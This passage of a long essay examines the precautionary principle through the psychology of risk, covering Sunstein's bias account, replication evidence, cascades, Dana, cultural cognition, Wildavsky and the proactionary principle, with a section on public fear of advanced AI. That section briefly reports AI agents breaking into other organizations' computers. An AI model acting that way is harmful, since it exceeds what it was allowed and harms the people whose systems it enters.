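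A rule can also satisfy the axioms without helping anyone choose. For example, a rule that ranked all options as equally good would have complete and transitive rankings. Circular preferences violate transitivity and also don't help the officials choose, since whichever of the three pesticides they pick, they prefer another one.

Peterson proposed keeping precaution as a guide to beliefs instead of choices. In March 2006, six healthy volunteers in London became critically ill after researchers gave them an experimental antibody called TGN1412 at almost the same time. Peterson argued that researchers who had assumed a new drug was dangerous until they had good evidence of its safety would have been more careful. Others had already suggested giving the antibody to one volunteer at a time. More generally, he thought risk assessors should prefer false positives to false negatives.

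This rule is about beliefs, so it does not violate any axiom about preferences or forbid any option. It can still distort decisions if assessors apply it to a new activity but not to the dangers of forgoing that activity. Peterson also rejected a reversed burden of proof, because people who already believe that modified food is safe should not have to change their minds without a reason. His argument is hard to reconcile with assuming that a new drug is dangerous until someone shows it is safe.

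## Do availability and probability neglect explain why precaution seems to give guidance?

Supporters of the precautionary principle usually feel sure what it requires, which is puzzling if the strong version forbids every option. Sunstein argued that they feel sure because they consider only some of the risks. Someone who thinks about a nuclear reactor melting down, but not about the smoke from the coal plants that would replace it, easily concludes that precaution means closing the reactor. Sunstein wrote that the principle becomes workable "if and only if those who apply it wear blinders". He attributed these blinders to five habits of thought: loss aversion, a belief that nature is benign, the availability heuristic, probability neglect, and neglect of a regulation's wider effects.

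Sunstein's "if and only if" is too strong. People who give extra weight to the duty not to harm, or who use the principle as a default for licensing new products, can consider every risk and still reach an answer. His explanation fits people who apply the strong version to one danger and overlook comparable ones, but it doesn't settle whether such a bias would discredit precaution.

### Loss aversion and the belief in a benign nature

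Loss aversion means that people dislike losing something more than they like gaining it. Sunstein thought this makes the harms of an activity stand out, because people see them as losses from the status quo, while they see the benefits that a restriction prevents as forgone gains. Golden rice fits this well, since a ban takes nothing away from a family that never had the rice.

In the classic experiments, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990, *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*) gave coffee mugs to half of a group of Cornell students and let the students trade. The typical owner would not sell for less than about $5.25, and the typical student without a mug would pay no more than about $2.75. Because the mugs were assigned at random, about half should have changed hands, but far fewer did.

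Later work has supported loss aversion in general more than it has supported this particular experiment. Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler (2005), in *The Willingness to Pay–Willingness to Accept Gap*, found that the difference between buyers' and sellers' prices disappeared when they trained participants and let them practice. Kai Ruggeri and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating Patterns of Prospect Theory for Decision under Risk*, asked more than 4,000 people in 19 countries Kahneman and Tversky's questions about gambles. Most of the original patterns held, though often more weakly.

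Even if loss aversion is real, it does not always favor precaution. It makes people protect what they already have, so they should be as wary of restrictions on old products as they are of new ones. This matches Sunstein's observation that people tolerate driving, which kills tens of thousands of Americans a year, but worry about genetically modified food. Loss aversion does not explain, however, why Germany closed reactors that had run for decades.

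Sunstein thought that loss aversion often goes with a belief that nature is benign, because people treat the natural state as the baseline and any intervention as damage. He cited a survey in which 85 percent of toxicologists rejected the statement that natural chemicals are generally less harmful than man-made ones. Most of the public trusts natural chemicals more. He also cited an estimate that human sources cause only 25 of the 1,265 cancer deaths from ionizing radiation in England each year. He conceded that the attitude makes some sense, because interfering with a complex system can cause unexpected trouble.

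The survey shows what people believe about chemicals, but not that the belief drives their demands for precaution. His own example of arsenic fits poorly with that explanation, since people demanded a stricter limit even though much of the arsenic occurs naturally.

### What comes easily to mind

People who use the availability heuristic judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested it in *Availability* (1973) by reading out lists of 39 names, each with 19 famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. Of the 99 participants who compared the numbers of men and women, 80 wrongly said that the sex with the famous names was more numerous. The famous names were also easier to remember, as other participants who tried to recall the lists remembered on average about 12 of them and 8 of the others.

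Stuart McKelvie reproduced the effect of fame with Canadian students in 1997. Another well-known experiment from the same paper has held up less well. Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, including K and R, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in the third position, but 105 people chose the first for most of the letters. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people can search their memories more easily by first letter. In *Are Judgments of the Positional Frequencies of Letters Systematically Biased Due to Availability?* (1998), Peter Sedlmeier, Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer tested a wider range of letters in German and found no such bias. Their participants' estimates followed the true frequencies, except that they overestimated the rare cases and underestimated the common ones.

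Sunstein uses the availability heuristic to explain why some risks are easier to notice than others. Arsenic is a famous poison, so its danger comes to mind at once, whereas it takes several steps of reasoning to see that a strict rule on nuclear power might push people toward something less safe. He also uses the heuristic to explain why countries differ in their attitudes to nuclear power. Three Mile Island gave Americans a vivid example of a nuclear accident, while France, which depends heavily on reactors, had no comparable event and no strong movement to ban them.

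The availability heuristic can make people careless as well as fearful. Sunstein noted that people on flood plains are much less likely to buy insurance if there hasn't been a recent flood, and that sales of earthquake insurance jump after an earthquake, then decline as memories fade. He called this "hardly irrational", since past events are often the best guide to future ones. Availability therefore predicts which dangers people will guard against, but it doesn't imply that they will guard against too many.

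### Electric shocks and small probabilities

Probability neglect differs from misjudging a probability because of availability. It means reacting to how bad an outcome is while hardly considering how likely it is. Sunstein's main evidence was an experiment in Rottenstreich and Hsee's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001). They asked participants how much they would pay to avoid a hypothetical experiment that carried some chance of a short, painful but harmless electric shock, or some chance of a $20 penalty. Different participants faced different probabilities. The median payments were as follows.

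| Outcome to avoid | 1 percent chance | 99 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

Participants' payments to avoid the penalty rose almost in line with the risk, but their payments to avoid the shock rose by less than half when it became 99 times as likely. Rottenstreich and Hsee thought that strong emotion makes people less sensitive to probability.

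Another possible explanation is that each participant saw only one probability and had nothing to compare it with. *A policy maker's dilemma* (McGraw, Todorov and Kunreuther 2011) cites a study in which people could not tell a chemical plant with a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of catastrophe from one with a 1 in 1 million chance. It says people need some context to know whether such a number is large. A third explanation is that people can easily multiply an amount of money by a probability, so that a 1 percent chance of losing $20 is worth 20 cents, but a shock has no number to multiply. *Valuing Money and Things* (McGraw, Shafir and Todorov 2010) argues that this difference, more than emotion, explains the results. Under either explanation, people would still respond poorly to probability, but the cause would not be fear.

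The replication record is thin and not encouraging. In another experiment in the same paper, 70 percent of participants preferred $50 to a kiss from their favorite movie star when both were certain, but only 35 percent preferred the money when each had a 1 percent chance. Many Labs 2, a large international project, repeated this test with several thousand people and found a tiny difference in the opposite direction, according to FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in an online atlas of replications. The atlas lists no repeat of the shock experiment, which is the one that matters for precaution. A related study by the same pair has a somewhat better but still mixed record, according to FORRT's *Music, Pandas, and Muggers*, which reports support for the finding that a gift's value affects people less when the gift is music books than when it is cash.

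Sunstein also ran his own survey on arsenic. People offered more to reduce the risk when he described the cancer deaths in gripping terms. With that description, raising the chance of death from one in a million to one in 100,000 changed their offers less than it did with neutral language. He and the economist Richard Zeckhauser later claimed more generally, in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, that people facing a small chance of something dreadful "will tilt toward excess action".

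By contrast, *High Stakes Decision Making* describes laboratory studies in which many people bid nothing for insurance against an unlikely loss, apparently because they treated the chance as zero. In another study, only 22 percent of participants asked for information about probabilities before making risky managerial decisions. Ignoring probability can therefore produce either panic or indifference, depending on whether the danger has caught someone's attention.

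Risk judgments also depend on which emotion people feel. *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* reports a study of 973 Americans after the September 11 attacks. Fear increased their estimates of risk and the precautions they planned, while anger reduced both.

### Insurance against terrorism

Eric Johnson, John Hershey, Jacqueline Meszaros and Howard Kunreuther looked for similar errors in insurance decisions in *Framing, probability distortions, and insurance decisions* (1993). They asked people to imagine a flight to London and say how much they would pay for $100,000 of life insurance. People offered an average of $14.12 for a policy covering death from terrorism and $12.03 for one covering death from any cause. This makes no sense, because the second covers everything the first does. Another group offered $10.31 for cover against mechanical failure. The offers for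 the two narrow policies added up to about twice the offer for the policy that included both.

Sunstein took the word "terrorism" to evoke images of disaster that crowd out thoughts of probability. Availability explains the result at least as well, because naming a cause helps people think of examples. Later research on this effect, which psychologists call unpacking, suggests that the examples have to be typical. *Typical Versus Atypical Unpacking and Superadditive Probability Judgment* (Sloman et al., 2004) found that listing unusual examples of an event made people judge it less likely. Researchers have cited the flight insurance question much more often than they have tested it. The choices were hypothetical, and the difference between the first two policies was only about $2.

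*Exaggerated Risk* summarizes several studies in which people were more cautious about a choice when it was described as insurance than when it was described as a gamble with the same odds and payoffs. This gives Sunstein some support, since advocates of precaution often describe it as a kind of insurance.

### Side effects out of view

Sunstein considered the neglect of a regulation's wider effects the most important of the five mechanisms. His evidence came from the psychologist Dietrich Dörner, who asked people to improve life in a simulated region with problems such as poverty, sick cattle and scarce water. Participants chose among many measures, and a computer calculated the results over the following decades. Many of them, including highly educated professionals, produced disasters. They added cattle without foreseeing that the herds would overgraze the land, or drilled wells without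 considering the effects on energy and the environment. The few who succeeded either took small, reversible steps or saw the whole set of effects at once.

Dörner's simulations resemble the regulatory problem more closely than experiments with mugs or lists of names do. But participants had to learn an unfamiliar world in a few hours, whereas a government has specialists, public comment and years of data. Interventions of every kind also led to bad outcomes in the simulations, which gives as much reason to worry about people who introduce new technologies as about people who restrict them.

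The best-replicated evidence for this part of the thesis is that, across different technologies, people who judge the risks to be high tend to judge the benefits to be low. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (2021) reports two large studies that found this pattern again for three technologies, although telling people that the benefits were low did not make them see more risk. Someone who thinks nuclear power is both dangerous and useless will not notice a trade-off in closing reactors, which is close to what Sunstein meant by blinders.

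### How alarm spreads

Timur Kuran and Sunstein (1999) explained in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* why individual errors might not cancel out in a large population. Most people know little about any given hazard and take other people's concern as evidence. The more people express concern, the more examples everyone hears and the more plausible the danger seems. Doubters keep quiet to avoid looking callous. Kuran and Sunstein used the term "availability entrepreneurs" for activists, journalists or companies that start this process deliberately. Politicians then respond to the demand for action.

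Kuran and Sunstein's main case was Love Canal, a neighborhood in Niagara Falls, New York, beside a dump where a chemical company had buried about 20,000 tons of waste. In 1978, after residents organized and reporters covered the story, the state moved more than 200 families away. In 1980 the EPA released a small study reporting chromosome damage among residents, which other scientists criticized because it had no proper control group. President Carter soon declared an emergency that allowed hundreds more families to leave. That December Congress passed the Superfund law, which pays for cleaning up hazardous waste sites. Kuran and Sunstein argued that nobody had ever shown that the waste seriously harmed residents' health, and that alarm had spread because it caused more alarm.

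Critics can answer that the harm was real. New York State researchers who followed the residents for decades found more premature births than expected among children born there before the evacuation, but no general excess of cancer. A belief that spreads through a cascade can also be true, and a justified alarm about asbestos would have spread in the same way.

The legal scholars Dan Kahan and Donald Braman raised another difficulty, which Sunstein acknowledged. In the American gun debate, some people readily recall shootings that gun control might have prevented, and others recall owners who fought off criminals. The availability heuristic does not explain why different people recall different examples. Kahan and Braman thought that people's cultural commitments determine which dangers they notice. If so, availability may result from people's attitudes to risk rather than cause them.

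### Driving after September 11

The best-known real-world test of these ideas involves Americans who drove instead of flying after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Gigerenzer's *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (2004) compared the last three months of 2001 with the same months of the previous five years and estimated that about 350 more people than usual had died on the roads, more than the passengers and crew on the four hijacked planes. His *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* (2006) extended the analysis to a full year and estimated about 1,500 extra deaths. Gigerenzer argued that people had avoided a vivid danger and exposed themselves to a greater but more familiar one.

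About 42,000 Americans a year were dying on the roads at the time, so 1,500 is less than 4 percent of the total. An estimate that small relative to the total depends heavily on how many people are assumed to have died without the attacks.

Researchers have also disputed why road deaths rose. In *Driving Under the Influence (of Stress)* (2009), Jenny Su and colleagues found no systematic nationwide increase in driving. They found that deaths rose mainly in the Northeast, near the attacks, where police also issued more citations for driving under the influence of alcohol or drugs. They suggested that stress was making people drive worse. In *9/11, Act II* (2012), Wolfgang Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer replied that driving had increased most in states with plenty of highways and cars, and that deaths had risen where driving had increased.

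Inconvenience may have played a part too. In *The Impact of Post-9/11 Airport Security Measures on the Demand for Air Travel* (2007), Garrick Blalock, Vrinda Kadiyali and Daniel Simon estimated that the introduction of baggage screening reduced passenger numbers by about 6 percent and led to about 129 additional road deaths in the last three months of 2002. Those travelers may simply have wanted to avoid a long wait at the airport. In Spain, Alejandro López-Rousseau found that people took fewer trains after the Madrid bombings of 2004 but did not drive more, and road deaths did not increase.

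Some Americans probably died because they or others drove instead of flying, but nobody knows how many of them were driving out of fear.

### From individuals to regulators

Nearly all this evidence concerns students and members of the public, most of them answering hypothetical questions, but Sunstein's thesis is also about governments. In a later review essay, *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment*, Sunstein (2005) wrote with suitable caution that people's errors about risk "seem to be replicated in existing policies".

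A bias can affect policy even if no official has it. McGraw and colleagues asked 111 Princeton students how much they would blame the government for failing to stop various terrorist attacks, and later how likely each attack was. On a scale from 0 to 6, the students assigned more blame for attacks with a hijacked plane (3.5) than for attacks with a truck bomb (2.9), although they considered the truck bomb more likely. Blame and perceived likelihood were almost uncorrelated. In further studies, emphasizing an attack's low probability changed how people wanted to spend money beforehand but did not reduce their blame afterward. An official who understands this has a good reason to overprotect against dramatic failures. The research did not include any officials, so it does not show how they respond to this incentive.

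There is some evidence that professionals also neglect small risks. Before September 11, American insurers covered terrorism in their ordinary commercial policies at almost no extra charge, even though the 1993 World Trade Center bombing had cost them $725 million. After bearing most of about $40 billion in losses in 2001, they excluded terrorism or charged very high prices for it. Kunreuther and Pauly (2012) suggest in *Terrorism Losses and All Perils Insurance* that insurers had ignored any risk below some threshold of concern. But the attacks also showed insurers, among other things, that a single event could cause enormous losses for many policyholders at once, so a perfectly rational insurer would have raised its prices too, though probably by less.

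Viscusi and James Hamilton studied regulators directly in *Are Risk Regulators Rational?* (1999), using the EPA's decisions about more than 100 Superfund sites. They concluded that common errors in judging risk and local political pressure had both influenced how strictly the agency cleaned up the sites. Sunstein's thesis needs this kind of evidence, but the study covers one program in one country.

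A more general test would check whether governments regulate vivid dangers more strictly than less vivid ones of similar size. It would also have to rule out other explanations. In late 2010 the German government extended the working lives of the country's reactors, then reversed course within days of Fukushima, although a tsunami could not have reached most German plants. Availability seems to explain the reversal well, but an important state election was also less than two weeks away, and many Germans had opposed nuclear power for decades.

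Officials sometimes openly cite public fear. The European Community defended its ban on hormone-treated beef before the World Trade Organization partly by pointing to consumers' worries, and in 1998 its appeals body ruled that the ban needed a scientific risk assessment. Sunstein thought consumers were genuinely afraid but neglected probability. He also believed that European farmers had invoked precaution to keep out American competitors who used genetically modified crops, and the beef ban likewise protected European producers from American imports.

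## Does the psychology discredit precaution?

Even if Sunstein is right that people demand precaution because some dangers are vivid and others are out of view, their demands may still be justified. A critic who cites this bias needs a further argument to show that precaution is mistaken.

### What the origin of a belief can show

The genetic fallacy is inferring that a belief is false from how someone came to hold it. Suppose a juror would convict any defendant from the next village. A defendant from that village may still be guilty, but the juror's vote is no evidence of it, so the court has to rely on other evidence, such as fingerprints. Likewise, if most people fear reactors because they remember Chernobyl, the number of frightened people is a poor reason to think reactors dangerous. Their fear has no bearing on engineers' estimates of the chance of a meltdown.

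Sunstein mostly avoided the fallacy, because he used the five habits of thought to explain the appeal of a rule he had already rejected as empty. His psychological explanation therefore depends on the paralysis objection and does not support it. If a defender answers that objection, for example by using the principle only as a default for licensing drugs, then the principle gives real guidance and there is no illusion left to explain.

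He did use the origin of a belief to weaken one argument for the principle, that so many treaties contain it. He suspected that the principle had itself spread through a cascade, in which negotiators assume that a phrase in earlier agreements must be sensible and a country that rejects it risks condemnation. If so, its appearance in fourteen international documents does not amount to fourteen independent judgments in its favor.

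Evidence of bias undermines a belief only if the bias would probably have produced it whether or not it was true. The availability heuristic often doesn't meet this condition, because real dangers also produce memorable accidents. The critic must also show that biases lead mainly to too much precaution. *Responsible Precautions for Uncertain Environmental Risks* (2019) takes that view, tracing much of the pressure for regulation to publicity about unlikely threats and to loss aversion. But one of Sunstein's examples suggests that bias can also lead to too little precaution. He noted that heat waves get little attention while air travel worries many people. The Chicago heat wave of 1995 killed more than 700 people, and the crash of TWA Flight 800 a year later killed 230.

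### When people react too little

The psychologist Ralph Hertwig and colleagues tested how people treat rare events in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004). Half of their 100 participants read the odds of each gamble. The others had to discover the odds by clicking two buttons that produced random outcomes, until they felt ready to choose. The table shows the share of each group that made two of the choices.

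| Choice | Read the odds | Sampled the outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Accept a certain loss of 3 to avoid a 10 percent chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
| Give up a certain gain of 3 for a 10 percent chance of winning 32 | 48% | 20% |

People who had read about the rare event usually paid to avoid it, and people who had learned from experience usually did not. This was partly because those learning from experience typically sampled each button about seven times, and the chance of seeing no large loss in seven draws is 0.9<sup>7</sup>, or 48 percent. Dirk Wulff and colleagues confirmed the difference in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (2018), which covered more than 70,000 choices, and found that small samples were its largest cause.

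The same arithmetic applies to officials. If a disaster has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, about 74 percent of thirty-year careers will pass without one. The legal scholar Farber (2012) explains in *Uncertainty* that in some complex systems, extreme events are much more likely than a bell curve would suggest, but still so rare that the data seldom contain any. Analysts therefore cannot tell how likely the worst outcomes are, even when they know a lot about ordinary ones.

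Sunstein's favored remedy for public fear is to rely more on experts who compare costs and benefits, but experts can also keep a danger out of view. Farber reports that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to discuss terrorist attacks on nuclear facilities in its environmental impact statements because the risk could not be quantified.

Outside the laboratory, Justin Gallagher (2014) found in *Learning About an Infrequent Event* that the number of flood insurance policies in American communities rose by about 9 percent after a flood and returned to its earlier level within about a decade. A single flood is weak evidence about the long-run risk, so this pattern looks more like memory fading than learning. It doesn't prove that people buy too little insurance in quiet years, since some may reasonably expect disaster aid.

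Many people also think misfortune is more likely to happen to others. In *Unrealistic Optimism About Future Life Events* (1980), Neil Weinstein asked 258 students to compare their own chances of 42 events with their classmates' chances. On average they rated themselves more likely to experience the good events and less likely to experience the bad ones. Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn objected in *Unrealistic Optimism About Future Life Events: A Cautionary Note* (2011) that unbiased people could give similar answers. Most people will never get a particular rare disease, so many people with accurate knowledge would correctly rate their own risk below average. Weinstein's result is therefore weaker evidence of under-reaction than Hertwig's.

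### Dana's defense

The law professor David Dana used the psychology to defend the principle in *A Behavioral Economic Defense of the Precautionary Principle* (2003). The costs of a regulation are usually certain and immediate, while the harm it prevents is uncertain and may be decades away. Dana argued that people give too little weight to uncertain future losses, so governments tend to regulate too little. The principle counters this tendency by telling officials not to wait for proof. Farber writes that the principle "may be part of the treatment" for limited human rationality rather than a symptom of it. Dana also thought the principle would lead to better information, because advocates of regulation could use it to demand more research.

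Kahneman and Tversky's *Prospect Theory* (1979) gives Dana's argument some support. In one problem, 92 percent of respondents preferred an 80 percent chance of losing 4,000 Israeli pounds to a certain loss of 3,000, although the gamble's expected loss is 3,200. An official who will not spend money now to avoid a larger and quite likely loss later is making the same choice. But 83 percent preferred a certain loss of 5 pounds to a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 5,000, where the expected losses are equal. So people tend to gamble when a described loss is likely and to pay for protection when it is very unlikely. Dana's argument fits a gradual, probable harm such as climate change much better than a publicized but unlikely one such as a reactor accident.

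Dana's argument is also limited because the benefits that a restriction prevents are often uncertain and delayed too. Nobody knows which patients an untested drug would save, or how many children would eat golden rice. If people neglect uncertain future losses, they will neglect these lost benefits as well, and a rule that draws attention only to the dangers of the new product will make that neglect worse.

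The size of the correction also matters. If officials counted each future death as half a death, counting it twice would restore the balance. The strong version goes much further and makes any plausible risk of serious harm decisive, whatever the opposing considerations. Dana's evidence supports giving uncertain harms more weight, as proportional versions of the principle do.

Farber proposes a method that guards against both kinds of neglect. Officials who cannot assign probabilities identify the best and worst outcomes plausible enough to consider, then give the worst one a weight, α, according to how pessimistic they want to be. If one credible model predicts that an activity will cause $1 billion of harm and another predicts $10 billion, an α of 0.7 puts the harm at 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 1, or $7.3 billion, so a precaution costing $5 billion is worthwhile. An α of 0.3 puts the harm at $3.7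 billion, and the precaution isn't worthwhile. Unlike most precautionary rules, this one also counts the loss of a very good outcome. Farber thinks it supports strong precaution on climate change and less on nanotechnology. The method doesn't determine α, but officials have to state their pessimism openly as a number, which makes it harder for a vivid story to influence them unnoticed.

### Errors or values?

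Sunstein and Dana both treat people as poor estimators of risk and disagree mainly about the direction of the error. Kahan and Braman, who had used the gun debate to question the availability heuristic, rejected that starting point in *Fear of Democracy* (2005), a review of Sunstein's *Laws of Fear* written with the psychologist Paul Slovic and John Gastil. They called his theory the "irrational weigher model" and proposed a "cultural evaluator" model in its place. They argued that people form beliefs about risk that reflect and reinforce their view of how society should be organized. People who prize free enterprise, for instance, have a reason to doubt that industry is dangerous, since admitting it would invite restrictions on commerce, while people who think industry makes society unequal will readily believe in the danger.

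The idea came from the anthropologist Mary Douglas and Wildavsky, the early critic of precaution, in their 1982 book *Risk and Culture*. Kahan and colleagues claimed that it explains better than Sunstein's theory why individuals differ so much, why experts disagree, and why political conflict over risk is so intense. On this account, even fear is partly a judgment. Kahan (2008) contrasts the view that emotions are a crude substitute for careful thought with the view that they express what a person thinks of the activity.

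If that is right, handing decisions to experts not only corrects mistakes but also removes the public's values from the law. Kahan and colleagues suggested that this might be the best defense of Sunstein's program, because arguing about costs and benefits lets a society avoid fighting over whose way of life the law should endorse. In a blog post, *Secret Ambition of Cass Sunstein* (2005), Kahan compared this with the way liberals use arguments about deterrence to avoid moral conflict over crime.

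In *Misfearing*, Sunstein (2006) replied that cultural cognition is a product of bounded rationality (the limits of human attention and reasoning) rather than an alternative to it. People pick up beliefs from those around them and let their moral and political commitments influence what they take to be the facts. He agreed that people neglect serious dangers as well as fear trivial ones, but he thought a democracy should respond to its citizens' values, not to their factual errors. Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, answered that a genuine commitment to democracy "forbids simply dismissing" public perceptions of risk as products of bounded rationality.

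Sunstein has the stronger position on questions of fact. Coal smoke kills people regardless of what anyone thinks of coal, and a voter who believes that reactors kill more people than coal plants is wrong about something that matters. Kahan and Slovic are right that facts leave many questions unsettled. People may reasonably care more about a danger that a company imposes on them than about one they choose, and a count of deaths leaves that preference out. In practice, it is often hard to tell a factual mistake from a difference in values, because a person who dislikes nuclear power for what it represents will usually say that it is unsafe. One test is whether better evidence about safety would change that person's mind.

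The cultural account does not answer the objections to the strong principle, but it suggests why opposing groups could each find the principle's advice obvious. One side sees a rule against reactors, and the other could see a rule against the poverty and illness that might follow from closing them. Values can justify caring more about one of these dangers, but the choice then rests on those values rather than on the principle.

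### Fear of advanced AI

These theories make conflicting predictions about AI. In *The Availability Heuristic, Intuitive Cost-Benefit Analysis, and Climate Change*, Sunstein (2005) used availability to explain why Europeans and Americans fear different risks, and thought the United States would probably not act strongly on climate change until some incident made the harm seem tangible. By the same reasoning, people would neglect the possibility of an AI catastrophe, because they have no past one to remember. But films such as *The Terminator* have given them a vivid picture of one, so availability could also lead them to exaggerate the risk.

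Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the effect of such stories in three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, reported in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). Reading about AI as a threat to human existence made people more worried about catastrophe, as the vividness account predicts. But they were still much more worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which fits the prediction that people neglect dangers without a precedent. The experiments measured concern soon after people read the stories, so they don't show how much decades of films have affected it.

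The Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share who said yes was 37 percent in 2021, 38 percent in December 2022, 52 percent in 2023 and 50 percent in 2025. The jump came in the months after ChatGPT became famous, which fits the availability heuristic, but people were also learning what the technology could do. Pew's question covers everything from job losses to chatbots, so it doesn't measure fear of catastrophe. In a 2025 YouGov poll, about four in ten Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. These answers don't show how likely people think that is, because someone who thinks the chance is 1 percent could sensibly be very concerned.

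In an October 2025 poll for the Future of Life Institute, which came closer to the subject of precaution, 64 percent of American adults said either that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. The first answer is almost exactly the strong version of the precautionary principle. The institute campaigns against building such systems, so the poll's wording deserves a close look. The result also can't show whether respondents had considered what society might lose by waiting, which Sunstein would want to know.

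He would probably also compare the public with experts. In a 2025 Pew report, 56 percent of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17 percent of the public. Yet when Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the median respondent put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster at 5 percent. These are opinions about something that has never happened, so they can't serve as a benchmark the way death rates do for coal. Many of the experts also work in the field, and on the cultural account we would expect that to affect their judgment.

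The cultural account has so far had less division to explain over AI than over climate change. In Pew's 2025 survey, 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI. Party is only a rough measure of cultural outlook, though, and opinion may divide as AI becomes a larger political issue.

In the summer of 2026, AI companies disclosed incidents in which AI agents had broken into other organizations' computers, giving the public concrete examples of AI risk. If polls showed more concern after the disclosures than before, that would not by itself show bias, because the incidents were also real evidence about what these systems can do. The rise would look more like availability bias if worry about unrelated harms, such as faked images, had risen just as much, or if concern faded over the following years without any improvement in safety, as interest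 in flood insurance does after a flood.

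## Are trial and error or the proactionary principle better guides?

Critics who reject the precautionary principle still need to explain how society should handle dangers that nobody fully understands. Wildavsky argued that people should mostly try things and learn from what goes wrong. Later writers turned a similar preference into formal principles that put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. Whether these approaches work better than precaution depends largely on whether people can notice and correct their mistakes.

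### Anticipation and resilience

In *Searching for Safety*, Wildavsky compared anticipation with resilience. Anticipation means predicting and preventing dangers before they do damage. Resilience is the capacity to cope with dangers once they appear and to recover from them. He counted a ban on selling a drug as anticipation, and an industry that can develop new drugs for new diseases as a source of resilience. He agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, but thought resilience was usually the better strategy.

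One reason is that most dangers people fear never occur, and nobody knows in advance which ones will. Suppose five of 100 conceivable dangers will occur, and a society can afford to guard against ten. If it picks the ten at random, it will prevent half of one disaster on average. The same money spent on hospitals, skilled engineers and financial reserves would help with any of the five.

People also learn from errors. *Carrying the Fire*, an essay on Wildavsky, quotes his remark that "without these errors, there is also less new learning". Harris and Holm had described how a ban on research can block the evidence needed to lift it. Wildavsky's point is broader, because what people learn from one failure often helps them elsewhere. Engineers who study a collapsed bridge learn about other bridges that nobody had thought dangerous. He also warned that people who no longer face old dangers may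 be more vulnerable when conditions change.

Wildavsky favored anticipation when people can predict a danger with some confidence and have a remedy that works and is fairly safe. Most vaccines against familiar diseases meet both conditions. If either condition fails, he recommended relying mainly on resilience.

These conditions give reasonable advice in some of the cases that critics of precaution discuss. They support the American rule on nitrites in bacon, where regulators knew the danger and had a cheap remedy. In the swine flu affair of 1976, when nobody could predict whether the epidemic would come, they support one adviser's proposal to store the vaccine. Storing it would have let the government respond to an outbreak without exposing people to side effects in the meantime.

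### Richer is safer

Wildavsky thought wealth was one of the main sources of resilience, because people can spend it on whatever danger turns up. Wildavsky (1980) observed in *Richer is Safer* that between 1870 and 1970 safety from accidents and disease had improved along with industry and wealth. An article on the economics website Econlib similarly compares countries, reporting that the formerly communist countries of Europe used two to four times as much energy and material per unit of output as capitalist ones and were many times more polluted. According to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Risks in the Modern World*, Wildavsky concluded that a safety regulation should at least save more people than it kills.

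That test is sensible, and Keeney tried to apply it by estimating deaths from regulatory costs. But the historical pattern doesn't show which regulations fail the test. During the same hundred years, governments took mostly anticipatory measures such as building sewers, chlorinating water and inspecting factories. Wealth paid for these measures, but it was not the only cause of the pattern.

Wildavsky also allowed that "richer is safer" might not hold at the highest levels of wealth. The newest estimate of deaths from regulatory costs fits that exception, since it implies that slightly more money now makes a rich country very little safer. "Richer is safer" is therefore a much better argument against expensive precautions in poor countries than in rich ones.

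### The proactionary principle

Wildavsky described a strategy and said when it fits, whereas the philosopher Max More wanted a rule to replace the precautionary principle. More is a transhumanist, someone who hopes technology will take people beyond their present biological limits. The proactionary principle grew out of a 2004 meeting of the Extropy Institute, a transhumanist organization. *The Proactionary Principle* (2005) starts from the claim that people's freedom to innovate is "highly valuable, even critical, to humanity", and puts the burden of proof on those who propose restrictions.

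Under the rest of the principle, decision-makers should consider every reasonable alternative, including no action, and count the opportunities lost by abandoning a technology. They should judge natural and technological risks by the same standard, and deal with proven threats before hypothetical ones. They should consider a restriction only if the possible harm is both significantly probable and severe, discount the harm if people could adapt to it, and make the restriction proportionate to the remaining harm. They should also set a date to review the decision.

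Taken alone, a rule that puts the burden of proof on those who propose restrictions has the same flaw as the strong precautionary principle. If they had to show that a restriction was harmless, they could not do so for the arsenic limit, since its cost might kill people, and the arsenic would stay in the water. So far the rule clearly requires leaving everything unregulated. But the reason for demanding proof is that restrictions can hurt people, and leaving arsenic in the water can hurt them too. If the rule also covers the choice not to regulate, it forbids both options, and the paralysis objection applies in reverse.

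More avoids this problem because his other instructions tell officials to compare the options. They can impose a restriction despite its costs if the harm it prevents is probable and large enough. The result is close to cost-benefit analysis with a presumption in favor of innovation, which matters most when the evidence is poor. The Toxic Substances Control Act shows the danger. It put a similar burden on the EPA, while the manufacturers best placed to supply the missing evidence had little reason to do so.

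The principle has two further weaknesses when the possible harm is catastrophic. First, it requires harm to be significantly probable as well as severe, which excludes unlikely disasters, however large, and leaves officials unsure what to do if nobody can estimate the probability. Second, its criteria for ranking threats can conflict. *The Proactionary Principle* gives priority to immediate threats over distant ones and to irreversible threats over temporary ones, so a distant but irreversible danger, such as the loss of an ice sheet, is low on one criterion and high on the other. Immediacy takes precedence if the criteria are listed in order of priority, but otherwise officials have to decide for themselves.

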